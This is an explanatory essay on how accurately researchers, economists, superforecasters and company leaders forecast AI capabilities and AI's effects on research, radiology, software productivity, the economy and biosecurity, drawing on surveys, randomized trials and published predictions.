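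GPT-4.1 had been trained on an enormous amount of text about AI, but this hardly helped it predict which research idea would win until it was also trained on thousands of examples with known outcomes. The same extra training helped the older model much less, and that model had less knowledge and was weaker in general. So the outcomes seem regular enough to learn, and researchers may just lack practice. Someone who runs a few dozen experiments a year, all on their own ideas, never sees anything like 6,000 examples with known outcomes. However, the model may have learned some superficial clue to which idea wins. Wen and colleagues checked for nearly 300 possible clues and found most of them harmless, but they say they can't rule this out.

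The experts also had a harder task than researchers usually face, because they had only nine minutes and a short summary of someone else's idea. Researchers choosing what to work on can run a small trial, look at the code and ask a colleague who tried something similar. Wen and colleagues also tested their system on 33 comparisons involving unpublished ideas, which researchers had spent an average of 103 hours each implementing. It got 21 right (63.6%), too few to be sure that it beat chance. No human experts made predictions on these comparisons.

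The 2026 follow-ups mostly concern models. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built a larger set of 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards. A small model they trained on past results reached 77.1%, while GPT-5 reached 61.1% without such training. *TasteVal* (2026) has models predict the score an experiment will get, and their error has fallen steadily since GPT-4 Turbo. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) mentions research in which records of past experiments improved models' predictions, which again suggests that feedback matters.

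Human forecasters did much better in one follow-up study. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) describes a test on 100 AI-related advances in which people and GPT-4o received the same background evidence. People answered 73.0% of the yes-or-no questions correctly and GPT-4o 52.5%. The questions covered matters such as whether an advance would prove feasible, which may be easier than ranking two methods that both looked good enough to publish. Most of the outcomes may also have already been public, because the organisers recruited people after many of the events had happened. They told participants to skip anything they recognised, but someone who has forgotten a particular paper may still know how its field developed. GPT-4o is also an old model by now.

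Quick feedback doesn't improve forecasts if the available cues don't predict the outcome. Website designers run A/B tests, which show different visitors different versions of a page and give a clear answer every time. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), 15 people with at least two years' experience of such tests predicted the results of 50. They were right 48.5% of the time overall and only 49.3% when they were highly confident. Their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50. More practice wouldn't help researchers if choosing between research ideas were equally unpredictable, but the trained model's 77% accuracy suggests that it isn't.

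DellaVigna and Pope's academics also lost their advantage over non-experts when they had to rank options. Someone who knows a field may know roughly how large effects tend to be without knowing which of two promising ideas will work better.

### Long-range answers that depend on the question

Surveys of AI researchers cover much more distant events, and the answers contradict each other. Grace and colleagues asked when two milestones would become feasible. The first, high-level machine intelligence, is reached when machines without human help can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The second, full automation of labor, sets the same standard for every *occupation*. For both, they told respondents to consider what would be possible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

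For each milestone, the survey team turned each person's answers into a curve showing how likely that person thought it was by each year, then averaged the curves. The headline date is the year the average reaches 50%. In the 2023 survey, that date was 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation.

The two forecasts seem to contradict each other, because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The organisers assigned the questions at random, so the 69-year gap isn't due to different kinds of people answering each one. The forecasts about tasks were also inconsistent. Respondents thought it would take 27 years before AI could solve long-standing problems in mathematics, such as the Millennium Prize Problems, but only 24 years before it could do everything better than people.

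The same gap has appeared in every round of the survey. The 2016 figures come partly from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and the 2024 figures from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a newspaper-style account of the latest round.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 45 and 122 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 38 and 142 |
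| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 24 and 93 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 18 and 74 |

Since 2022, the predicted times to both milestones have shortened in roughly the same proportion. In each of those three surveys, respondents put the second milestone about four times as far away as the first, up from a little under three times in 2016, so the contradiction remains. Researchers respond to news in a similar way whichever question they get, but their starting estimates depend on the wording.

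Asking for a year instead of a probability also changes the answer. Half of the respondents named the year by which they thought a milestone would be 50% likely, and the other half gave the chance that it would happen within a fixed number of years. For the milestone of machines being able to do every task, those who named a year put it 17 years away, while the probabilities from the other group implied 34 years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives an example from the question about when machines could replace shop assistants. About 15% of those who named a year said 2043 or later, but half of those who gave a probability put the chance by 2043 at 50% or lower. If respondents had settled beliefs, these shares would be about the same.

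One reply is that tasks and occupations really are different. Grace and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the gap:

- Only the question about tasks told people to assume that no major disruption would interrupt science.
- People may imagine more physical work when they think of occupations.
- They may have answered about adoption despite the instructions. Sarma and colleagues appear to make this mistake themselves when they describe full automation of labor as requiring "economic deployment".
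- Before they forecast full automation, respondents considered four particular occupations and named one they expected to be among the last to go. Thinking about a hard case may make the whole milestone seem further off.

Disruption can't explain much. In Adamczewski's tables, the median respondent who gave probabilities put a 50% chance on every task within 40 years, but only 10% on every occupation within 50. If disruption were the whole reason, they would have to think that there was roughly an 80% chance of something stopping science for decades. The other explanations are more plausible, but they mostly describe people misreading the question or changing their minds when they think about it harder. Neither is a good reason to trust the answer. (The jobs that respondents most often named as the last to go were in computing and mathematics, which includes their own.)

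Adamczewski treats the two milestones as one question asked in two ways and pools the answers, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He points out that the survey team already pools people who named years with people who gave probabilities. Pooling also makes it harder to quote only the more exciting number. Of seven articles he found that cited either date from the 2023 survey, six gave only the date for tasks and the other gave both. But a compromise between two contradictory answers may not match what anyone believes, so it is safer to report both answers.

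### What the 13-year shift shows

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were 14 months apart, the date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task moved 13 years closer. It had moved by only one year in the six years before that. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys, and they evidently surprised many researchers.

The shift was probably a real change of opinion. Even the higher of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was below the previous year's combined figure of 37. The organisers had started inviting people from six publication venues instead of two, but this didn't noticeably affect the results. However, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that a much smaller group, who answered in 2016 and again in 2019, moved their combined date later, from 2062 to 2076, though the sample was too small to rule out chance.

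Forecasts for particular tasks barely changed over the same 14 months. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 had their forecast dates move earlier and 11 had them move later, and the average shift was one year. Many of these tasks were forecast to be less than ten years away, so their dates had less room to move. Still, researchers revised their forecast for AI doing everything by 13 years, apparently without learning much that changed their minds about specific tasks such as folding laundry or writing songs.

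Researchers disagree more than they seem to realise. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers for the chance that machines would do every task better than humans within 20 years, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 4% to 75%. But 44% of respondents thought their views differed "not much" from the typical AI researcher's about when this would happen.

In the 2024 round, the forecast moved another five years earlier, to 2042. The organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 responses, and they think the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies. They collected the answers in December 2024 but didn't publish them until September 2026, so the forecast was already 21 months old when it appeared. These surveys are good evidence that researchers now expect powerful AI sooner than they used to, but they don't give much reason to trust any particular year.

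### Specialists or people who follow many trends

Someone who wants a forecast could rely on specialists in the technique, or on people who know less about it but also follow computing, investment, chips and earlier technologies. The best argument for specialists is that they know what is left to solve. Steinhardt could list in advance where gains on the MATH benchmark would come from, which an outsider with a chart could not do. Specialists are also better placed to notice when a trend is about to break. Grace and colleagues argue that AI researchers are among the people best placed to make informed guesses because they are familiar with the technology and its past progress.

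But they also note that AI researchers have no special training in forecasting and may know little about the non-technical causes of progress. The researchers' own answers suggest that those causes matter. Asked which input, if halved, would have slowed the past decade's progress most, they put the falling cost of computing first, and researchers' effort and better algorithms last. Chip engineers and economists may know more than machine-learning researchers about the future cost of computing. Sarma and colleagues want to bring econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology into AI forecasting, partly because people with similar training may share blind spots. They also observe that people in the same organisation, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions, so technical depth isn't enough to produce agreement.

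A simple model shows when each kind of knowledge is worth more. Suppose

years until a milestone = progress still needed / progress per year

A specialist may know more about the first quantity, and someone who follows many trends may know more about the second. If the errors are unrelated and not too large, the percentage error in the answer is roughly

√(error in progress needed² + error in pace²)

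If both are uncertain by 50%, the date is uncertain by about 71%. A specialist who cuts the first error to 20% reduces the total only to 54%, because the pace is still uncertain by 50%. Over the next six months, though, the pace might be uncertain by only 10%, in which case the same specialist knowledge reduces the total from 51% to 22%.

The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why it can make sense to rely mostly on a specialist to predict next spring's benchmark results, but much less to predict what AI will do in 2045. Specialists would help most with long-range forecasts by explaining what they think is still missing and how they would recognise it, so that people who understand funding and chips can estimate how long it will take.

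## Forecasting AI's effects on work, the economy and public safety

Forecasting what AI will change requires knowing more than what AI will be able to do. For example, machine-learning researchers have special knowledge of only part of the forecast that AI will replace radiologists by 2035. For it to come true, hospitals would also have to find the technology useful, buy it, and then decide that they need fewer radiologists.

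### The links in an impact forecast

The radiology forecast has roughly four links, and different people know about each of them.

| Link | What has to happen | Who knows most about it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI reads scans as accurately as radiologists do in tests | Machine-learning researchers |
| Usefulness in practice | It stays accurate on a hospital's own patients and saves staff time | Radiologists, and people who run trials in hospitals |
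| Adoption | Most hospitals buy it and rely on it | Hospital managers, regulators, economists who study how technology spreads |
| Effect on jobs | Hospitals employ far fewer radiologists | Labour economists, health-service planners |

The forecast comes true by this route only if every link holds, so its probability is

P(replaced) = P(capable) × P(useful) × P(adopted) × P(jobs lost)

where each probability assumes that all the earlier links have held. Suppose the four are 90%, 60%, 50% and 20% (all invented). Their product is 5.4%. If a machine-learning researcher then proves that the capability is certain to arrive, the answer rises only to 6%. If a labour economist shows that the last number should be 50% instead of 20%, it rises to 13.5%. With these numbers, even perfect knowledge of AI would hardly change the forecast.

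Splitting a forecast into steps can also make it too low. Suppose there are two equally likely futures. In one, AI is so good that usefulness, adoption and job losses each have an 80% chance. In the other, each has a 20% chance. Someone who estimates the three steps separately will give each 50% and multiply them to get 12.5%. The correct answer is the average of 0.8³ and 0.2³, which is 26%. An AI researcher could fairly accuse economists of this mistake, because a strong enough system might make every later step more likely. The sequence also leaves out other routes to job losses. For example, a hospital short of money might replace radiologists with software that is cheaper but less accurate.

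### Hinton on radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton helped found deep learning, the technique behind modern image recognition and chatbots, and later won a Nobel Prize. At a machine-learning conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that people should stop training radiologists and that there were already plenty of them. The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

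The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that two other leading AI researchers, Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, were on stage with Hinton and that nobody objected. The argument seemed compelling at the time because deep learning had just had great success at diagnosing disease from images.

Radiologists have done well since then. Their average salary was $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in Fortune. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Eight years after Hinton's remark, a trainee doctor described in The New Republic the largest shortage of radiologists in history, with some centres months behind on scans. The doctor knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of predictions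 like Hinton's.

Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his recommendation. The prediction was mostly about the first link, where Hinton had expertise. The recommendation depended on all four links holding soon, because radiologists take years to train and then work for decades. Hinton's claim that there were already plenty of radiologists was about the medical workforce, which a computer scientist has no particular reason to know about.

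It also matters how many scans doctors order. Roughly,

radiologists needed = number of scans × time per scan / working time per radiologist

If AI cuts the time per scan by 30% while the number of scans grows by 50%, hospitals need 5% more radiologists (0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05). Cheaper and faster scans may encourage doctors to order more. Someone could therefore correctly predict how much time AI will save per scan and still be wrong about whether jobs will disappear.

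According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, Hinton told *The New York Times* in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects AI and radiologists together to interpret most medical images.

The narrower claim is easier to defend, but it wouldn't have justified the advice. The Decoder, an AI news site, says Hinton reduced a whole profession to one of its tasks. Admitting an error only in timing also concedes more than it seems to. A prediction that AI will take over some day can hardly turn out wrong, but a student choosing a specialty in 2016 needed to know whether the job would exist in 2026.

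However, this is a single forecast, and people remember it because it was so confident and failed so publicly. It shows how an AI expert can go wrong outside the field, but not how often that happens. To find that out, someone would have to collect many such forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes.

### METR's trial with software developers

AI experts should be much better at forecasting AI's effects on programming than on radiology, because most of them write code themselves. Researchers could also compare several groups' forecasts about programming with a measured result.

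*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial run by METR. Sixteen experienced developers, paid $150 an hour, listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly chose whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

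Becker and colleagues also asked economists and machine-learning experts to predict the result. The machine-learning experts came from leading AI companies and universities, while the economists were mostly academics and PhD students. Both groups received detailed information about the study, including which projects it covered and how many of the developers had used AI tools before.

| Group | Change in working time with AI |
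|---|---|
| 34 economists, forecast | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | −38% |
| 16 developers, forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| The same developers, estimate afterwards | −20% |
| **Measured result** | **+19%** |

All the groups expected AI to save time, but tasks took longer with it. The trial was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown was 2% to 39%. The slowdown may therefore have been slight, but the result is hard to reconcile with any of the forecasts.

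The machine-learning experts' and economists' forecasts were only one percentage point apart, so knowing about AI made no visible difference. Both groups may have relied on the same published studies. Two earlier experiments had found time savings of 21% and 56%, but on artificial tasks, such as writing a very basic web server from scratch. The developers, who knew their own projects, came closest, but they got the direction of the effect wrong.

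The experts had some incentive to be accurate. Most could earn up to $50, minus a penalty that grew with the square of their error. Someone who forecast a 39% time saving would have earned about $18, and someone who forecast no effect would have earned about $49.

The developers' predicted task times had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, and AI didn't slow them down on the tasks where they had expected it to help most. They could tell which tasks suited AI but misjudged its overall effect. DellaVigna and Pope found the reverse when academics predicted experimental results.

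More worryingly, the developers hardly changed their minds after finishing the work, still believing that AI had saved them 20% of their time. Someone who completes a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken without it, so even daily use doesn't provide the clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skilled judgement. Some developers also reported that using AI took less effort, which may have made it feel quicker.

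The trial shows that an AI can be capable without being useful. Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often write the core code for a task. But it left out documentation and important tests, and these projects had very high standards. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. They also knew their projects so well that the AI had less to add. Becker and colleagues say AI could still save a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

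#### The 2026 follow-up

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In a follow-up post, METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who returned from the first trial (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

METR calls these figures unreliable, mainly because some developers no longer wanted to work without AI. The lower pay of $50 an hour probably also discouraged people from taking part. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. For example, if a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 60% of the time on four of them and nothing on the other six, it would save her 24% overall. If she submits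 only the six, the trial will measure no saving.

METR thinks that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and that the measured savings are likely too low. If so, the experts who forecast large savings in early 2025 may have been too early, as Hinton says he was. But they were forecasting the result of a particular trial with particular tools, and they were wrong about that result.

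#### What people say about their own productivity

Because such trials have become hard to run, METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics, from February to April 2026. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. But when METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. One version asked how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them.

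METR expected the measure of speed to give the bigger number, because people do extra work when it takes less time. A researcher who builds an elaborate dashboard in an hour may have saved days of work that nobody would otherwise have done. Forecasts of how much AI will speed up AI research can also be too high if they count the time saved on such work.

There are other reasons to distrust even the lower numbers. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. Seven respondents answered ten times or more to at least two of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff claimed smaller gains than any other subgroup. Perhaps knowing the results of the first trial made them more realistic, though METR accepts that they may have overcorrected or may do different work.

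The median respondent expected their work to be worth 2.5 times as much with AI by March 2027, up from 2 times in March 2026. A second survey could show whether people report the gains they expected, but not whether those gains are real.

### What economists and AI experts expect for the economy

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, also published as NBER working paper 35046, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about national output and employment. Of the AI experts, 27 came from AI companies and 25 work on AI policy. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants an average of eight hours.

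Each participant forecast US economic growth and several other outcomes, then repeated the forecasts assuming that AI progress up to 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI does better than people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and shortens years of research to months or days. On average, economists gave this scenario a probability of 14%, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%.

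The table shows the median forecasts. Growth is the yearly average over five years, and participation is the share of adults who are working or looking for work.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Growth, 2045–2049, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
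| Participation in 2050 | 58.3% | 60% | 58.2% | 60% |
| Participation in 2050, if AI progress is rapid | 55% | 54% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

Recent participation was about 62% and growth about 2.4%, so the groups expected growth to change little this decade. Their growth forecasts are still fairly optimistic by professional standards, since eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected for 2025–2029 were between 1.9% and 2.1%.

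The groups' growth forecasts diverge when they all have to assume the same rapid progress in AI. Economists forecast growth of 3.5% a year, which would double the economy in 20 years, while AI experts forecast 5.3%, which would double it in a little over 13. Economists expected labour force participation to fall to 59.2% by 2050 even with slow AI progress, mostly because the population is ageing. With rapid progress, they expected it to fall to 55%, a difference of around 10 million people. They still forecast unemployment of only 6% in 2050 in the rapid scenario, because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. The AI experts forecast 8%.

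Economists and superforecasters also disagreed about adoption. Assuming rapid progress, the median economist expected workers to use generative AI in 62% of their hours by 2050, while the median superforecaster expected 33%. Yet the superforecasters forecast faster growth in the same scenario, so they must expect more output from each hour of use, or growth from something else.

#### Disagreement about AI or about economics

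An earlier analysis by Cunningham (2025) had concluded that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variance, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread. The split starts from the identity

total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance between the scenarios' averages

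They then divided each part into the uncertainty that individual economists expressed about their own forecasts and the disagreement between economists. For growth in 2025–2029, the shares were:

| | What happens to the economy in a given AI scenario | Which AI scenario happens |
|---|---|---|
| Individual economists' own uncertainty | 78.7% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists | 16.1% | 0.3% |

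Most of the spread comes from economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts. About 98% of the disagreement between them (16.1 out of 16.4) is about how AI will affect the economy, and 2% is about how quickly AI will improve. For participation in 2050, disagreement about economic effects accounts for 39.7% of the total variance, and disagreement about AI progress for 0.2%.

This method combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so if one economist expects slow progress and another expects moderate progress, it wrongly counts their disagreement as one about economics. A rough calculation suggests that this doesn't overturn the result for this decade. The median economist forecast growth of 2.0% with slow progress and 2.6% with moderate progress. The middle half of the economists gave the slow scenario a probability between about 17% and 60%. Moving those 43 points of probability from slow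 to moderate raises expected growth by only about 0.26 percentage points, while the middle half of their growth forecasts spanned a full point, from 2% to 3%.

The result for 2050 is less secure. The scenarios describe AI only up to 2030, so two economists could agree on rapid progress until then but disagree about AI progress over the following twenty years, and the method would count that as disagreement about economic effects. Karger and colleagues also accept that participants may have imagined different things when they read the same scenario, although the participants' written reasons suggest most imagined something similar.

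Economists expected modest growth mainly because new technologies spread slowly. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity, and to limits on energy and chips. This is base-rate reasoning, and economists probably know the history better than AI researchers do. But none of those technologies could do research by itself, so the comparison may not hold in the rapid scenario. In some economic models, growth keeps accelerating if AI can automate both production and research. AI experts may be better than economists at judging whether that kind of AI is close, but worse at judging what would hold it back.

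The study has weaknesses too. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts and ended up with 121. They awarded prizes for well-argued reasons rather than accuracy, and showed participants charts of past data, which may have drawn the forecasts towards historical levels.

So far, these forecasts show only what the groups believe. Actual growth in 2025–2029 will be little help in judging which group was more accurate, because their median forecasts are at most 0.1 points apart. The groups disagree much more about growth after rapid progress in AI, but nobody can score those forecasts unless rapid progress happens.

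### Virology experts and AI biosecurity forecasts

Forecasts about AI and biological weapons also depend on a chain of conditions. AI has to be capable enough to help, the help has to work in a real laboratory, and someone has to want to use it to cause an epidemic. Biologists know a lot about laboratory work, but they don't necessarily follow what the latest AI systems can do.

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* described a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, reports that the median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI had gained several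 abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving.

The experts and superforecasters also forecast when AI would match such a team. Both groups chose dates in the future, but tests suggested that AI could already do it by the time the institute published the study. The biologists knew laboratory work but underestimated AI. The superforecasters, who specialised in neither biology nor AI, underestimated it too. Hinton's mistake was almost the opposite of the biologists', because he knew what AI could do but not how hospitals worked.

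The mistake matters because the experts estimated that the risk would be five times as high once AI had those abilities. That doesn't mean the real risk is now 1.5%, because the test was only one of several conditions, and answering questions about laboratory work isn't the same as helping someone do it. The experts may also have assumed that an AI system this good at virology would arrive alongside other dangerous advances. But the 0.3% figure partly depends on a view of AI that was soon out of date.

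As with the XPT's extinction forecasts, a year without an epidemic would hardly show whose estimate was better. Researchers can score only forecasts of the steps that lead up to an epidemic.

A group called Active Site ran a randomized trial of whether access to mid-2025 language models improves people's laboratory skills, and superforecasters and experts in biosecurity or virology predicted the result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the superforecasters were more accurate. This is only one trial, but it tested practical skills, where laboratory experience ought to have helped forecasters most.

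After seeing the trial's results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. They also thought that such an outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold improvement from AI. Their estimates moved much closer together once they knew the results and one another's forecasts, but that doesn't show the new estimates are more accurate.

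## Industry researchers, academic researchers and company leaders

Researchers at AI companies have a reputation for expecting faster progress than academics do. If that reputation is accurate, the results of a survey of "AI experts" depend heavily on which experts it reaches. Surveys reach few people at frontier companies, which build the most capable models. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, only nine of the 272 experts gave a frontier company as their employer.

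### What LEAP's comparison can detect

Murphy and colleagues looked for such a divide among LEAP's computer scientists, industry employees, economists and policy experts. They compared each of the six pairs of fields on 68 forecasts, taken from 14 questions where one direction clearly means more AI progress. The two fields differed significantly in 32 of the 408 comparisons, or 7.8%. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 20. They considered the two numbers similar and concluded that experts in the four fields largely predict the same future.

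If the 408 comparisons were independent, chance would produce 32 or more significant results only about 1% of the time, which would suggest that some of the differences are real. But the same people answered all the questions, and one question can produce many forecasts. The question on driverless taxis produced six, because panelists gave low, middle and high estimates for each of two years. A field with a few extra enthusiasts for driverless cars might differ from another field on all six. An average correlation of only 0.01 between the results would raise the standard deviation of the number of significant results from 4 to 10, and 32 would then not be unusual.

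The count is therefore weak evidence that the fields differ. It is also weak evidence that they agree, because the groups are small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between two groups, the gap has to be about

2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

standard deviations, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in each.

| Groups compared | Gap needed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 339 experts and 1,400 members of the public | 0.17 |
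| 76 computer scientists and 76 industry employees | 0.45 |
| 76 computer scientists and the 20 employees of five leading AI companies | 0.70 |

These are best cases, since not everyone answered every survey. LEAP's experts expected faster progress than the public did, by roughly 0.3 standard deviations on average. If industry employees differed from computer scientists by that much, the test would miss the difference more than half the time.

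Grouping all industry employees together makes it harder to detect a difference between academics and people at the leading companies. If the 20 people at the five leading companies expect faster progress than everyone else by half a standard deviation, and the other 56 industry employees have the same expectations as academics, the industry average is only 0.13 standard deviations above the academic average. A comparison of the two groups would detect that difference about 13% of the time.

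Adding up all six pairs could also hide a difference in one of them. If five pairs produced the 17 false positives expected by chance, the last pair would account for the other 15 of the 32. That is 22% of its 68 forecasts, about what a real gap of 0.2 standard deviations would produce. Murphy and colleagues saw no systematic differences, so this probably didn't happen, but the total of 32 can't rule it out. A more informative test would combine each panelist's answers into one measure of how fast they expect progress to be, then compare the fields on that measure.

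A very large divide between industry employees and academics is unlikely, because LEAP's test would almost always have detected a gap of a full standard deviation. A small gap wouldn't matter much in practice. If the two groups differed by 0.2 standard deviations, working in industry or academia would explain only about 1% of the variation between individuals, so asking a particular researcher what they expect would be more reliable than guessing from their employer.

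### Employers and expected progress

The larger surveys of AI researchers provide little evidence on whether forecast timelines vary by employer. In the 2016 survey, 82% of respondents worked in academia and 21% in industry, with some overlap. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* tests whether gender, citations, seniority, question wording or the region where respondents took their first degree predicted their forecasts, but not whether their employer did. Forecasts differed greatly by region. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task within 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it to take 74.

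In Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey, described in *Forecasting AI Progress*, region and question wording also predicted the dates people gave. Academics were more likely than industry researchers to reply, so they are overrepresented among the "AI researchers" in the survey's headline results. Grace and colleagues again found that people who had studied in Asia gave earlier dates, this time by 11 years, and found no significant effect of citations or time in the field. They compared industry and academic researchers on how good or bad they thought advanced AI would be, rather than on their dates.

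Two surveys from 2025, one by McClain and colleagues for the Pew Research Center and one by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London, can't settle the question either. Murphy and colleagues point out that neither asked for forecasts. Pew asked for opinions about AI's impact over the next twenty years, which no later measurement could prove right or wrong. O'Donovan and colleagues found a link between researchers' optimism about AI and their views on whether human-level machine intelligence is inevitable, but people who think it is inevitable can still differ by fifty years on when it will arrive.

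The most direct evidence of a divide comes from the interviews in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues asked 25 researchers whether AI will take over AI research and then improve itself faster and faster. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had left such companies, and nine were academics. Most of the frontier researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. The academics' views varied more, and several thought automation would require a conceptual breakthrough.

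The interviewees gave different explanations for the divide. One said that people inside the companies had seen confident arguments against further progress fail year after year. Academics described a culture where people are rewarded for criticism and remember decades of broken promises about AI. One academic said that anyone at a university who talks about an intelligence explosion risks looking like a crackpot, while a researcher at a frontier company said that its leaders encourage such discussions. Some interviewees also mentioned money and the tendency of believers to join the companies.

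These interviews are more useful for understanding why people disagree than for measuring how much they do. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found ten of the 25 participants through recommendations and professional contacts. A language model sorted the transcripts into categories. There were also clear exceptions, such as a professor who saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work and a frontier researcher who expected gradual change rather than an explosion.

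The interviews and LEAP's results are compatible. LEAP's "industry" group is much broader than the staff of frontier companies, and LEAP's questions are mostly about measurable outcomes such as test scores and investment. People could agree about next year's scores and still disagree about whether AI will eventually set off runaway progress. The common belief therefore has some support for frontier companies and for the most dramatic scenarios, but hardly any for industry as a whole.

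### Employers and expected risk

Someone can expect fast progress without expecting it to end badly, and the surveys have better data on how people expect it to end. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes of machines that can do every task better than people. The table gives the median for each outcome, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

| Long-run outcome | Median in industry | Median in academia |
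|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 12.75% | 10% |
| More good than bad | 30% | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% |
| More bad than good | 15% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% |

Industry researchers were slightly more hopeful than academic researchers about the good outcomes, but the two groups' medians for the bad ones were identical. When asked directly about the chance that AI causes human extinction, both groups gave a median of 5%. Answers to this question varied more with how much respondents had thought about it and where they had studied. The median was 9% among those who had thought a lot about the question and 5% among those who had thought little about it. It was 10% among those who had studied in Asia and 5% among those who had studied in Europe or North America.

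"Industry" here includes researchers at all sorts of companies. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, 20 of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, and most of those who showed little concern were academics. Frontier researchers may therefore worry more than academics about this risk, partly because they think it is closer.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey that asked 111 AI professionals how soon they would like AGI. Safety researchers mostly wanted it eventually but not soon, while people in industry were more divided. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and only 16%, or roughly 18 people, worked in industry. The answers are preferences rather than forecasts. Someone who wants AGI to come slowly may still expect it within a few years, and may want it to come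 slowly for that reason.

### How far company leaders are ahead of the panel

The gap between company leaders and other experts is much easier to see.

| Who | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | December 2024 | AI likely to surpass any single human by the end of 2025, and maybe all humans by 2027 or 2028 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027 |
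| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | AGI probably during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | August 2025 | AGI in perhaps five to ten years, possibly closer to five |
| Median LEAP expert | April–May 2026 | AGI by 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

The median LEAP expert put an 80% chance on AGI arriving before 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. If it does arrive by then, the median expert gave it a 25% chance of coming by 2039. Multiplying the two gives a chance of about 20% by 2039, ten years after the end of Trump's term. (This is rough, because the two medians may come from different people.)

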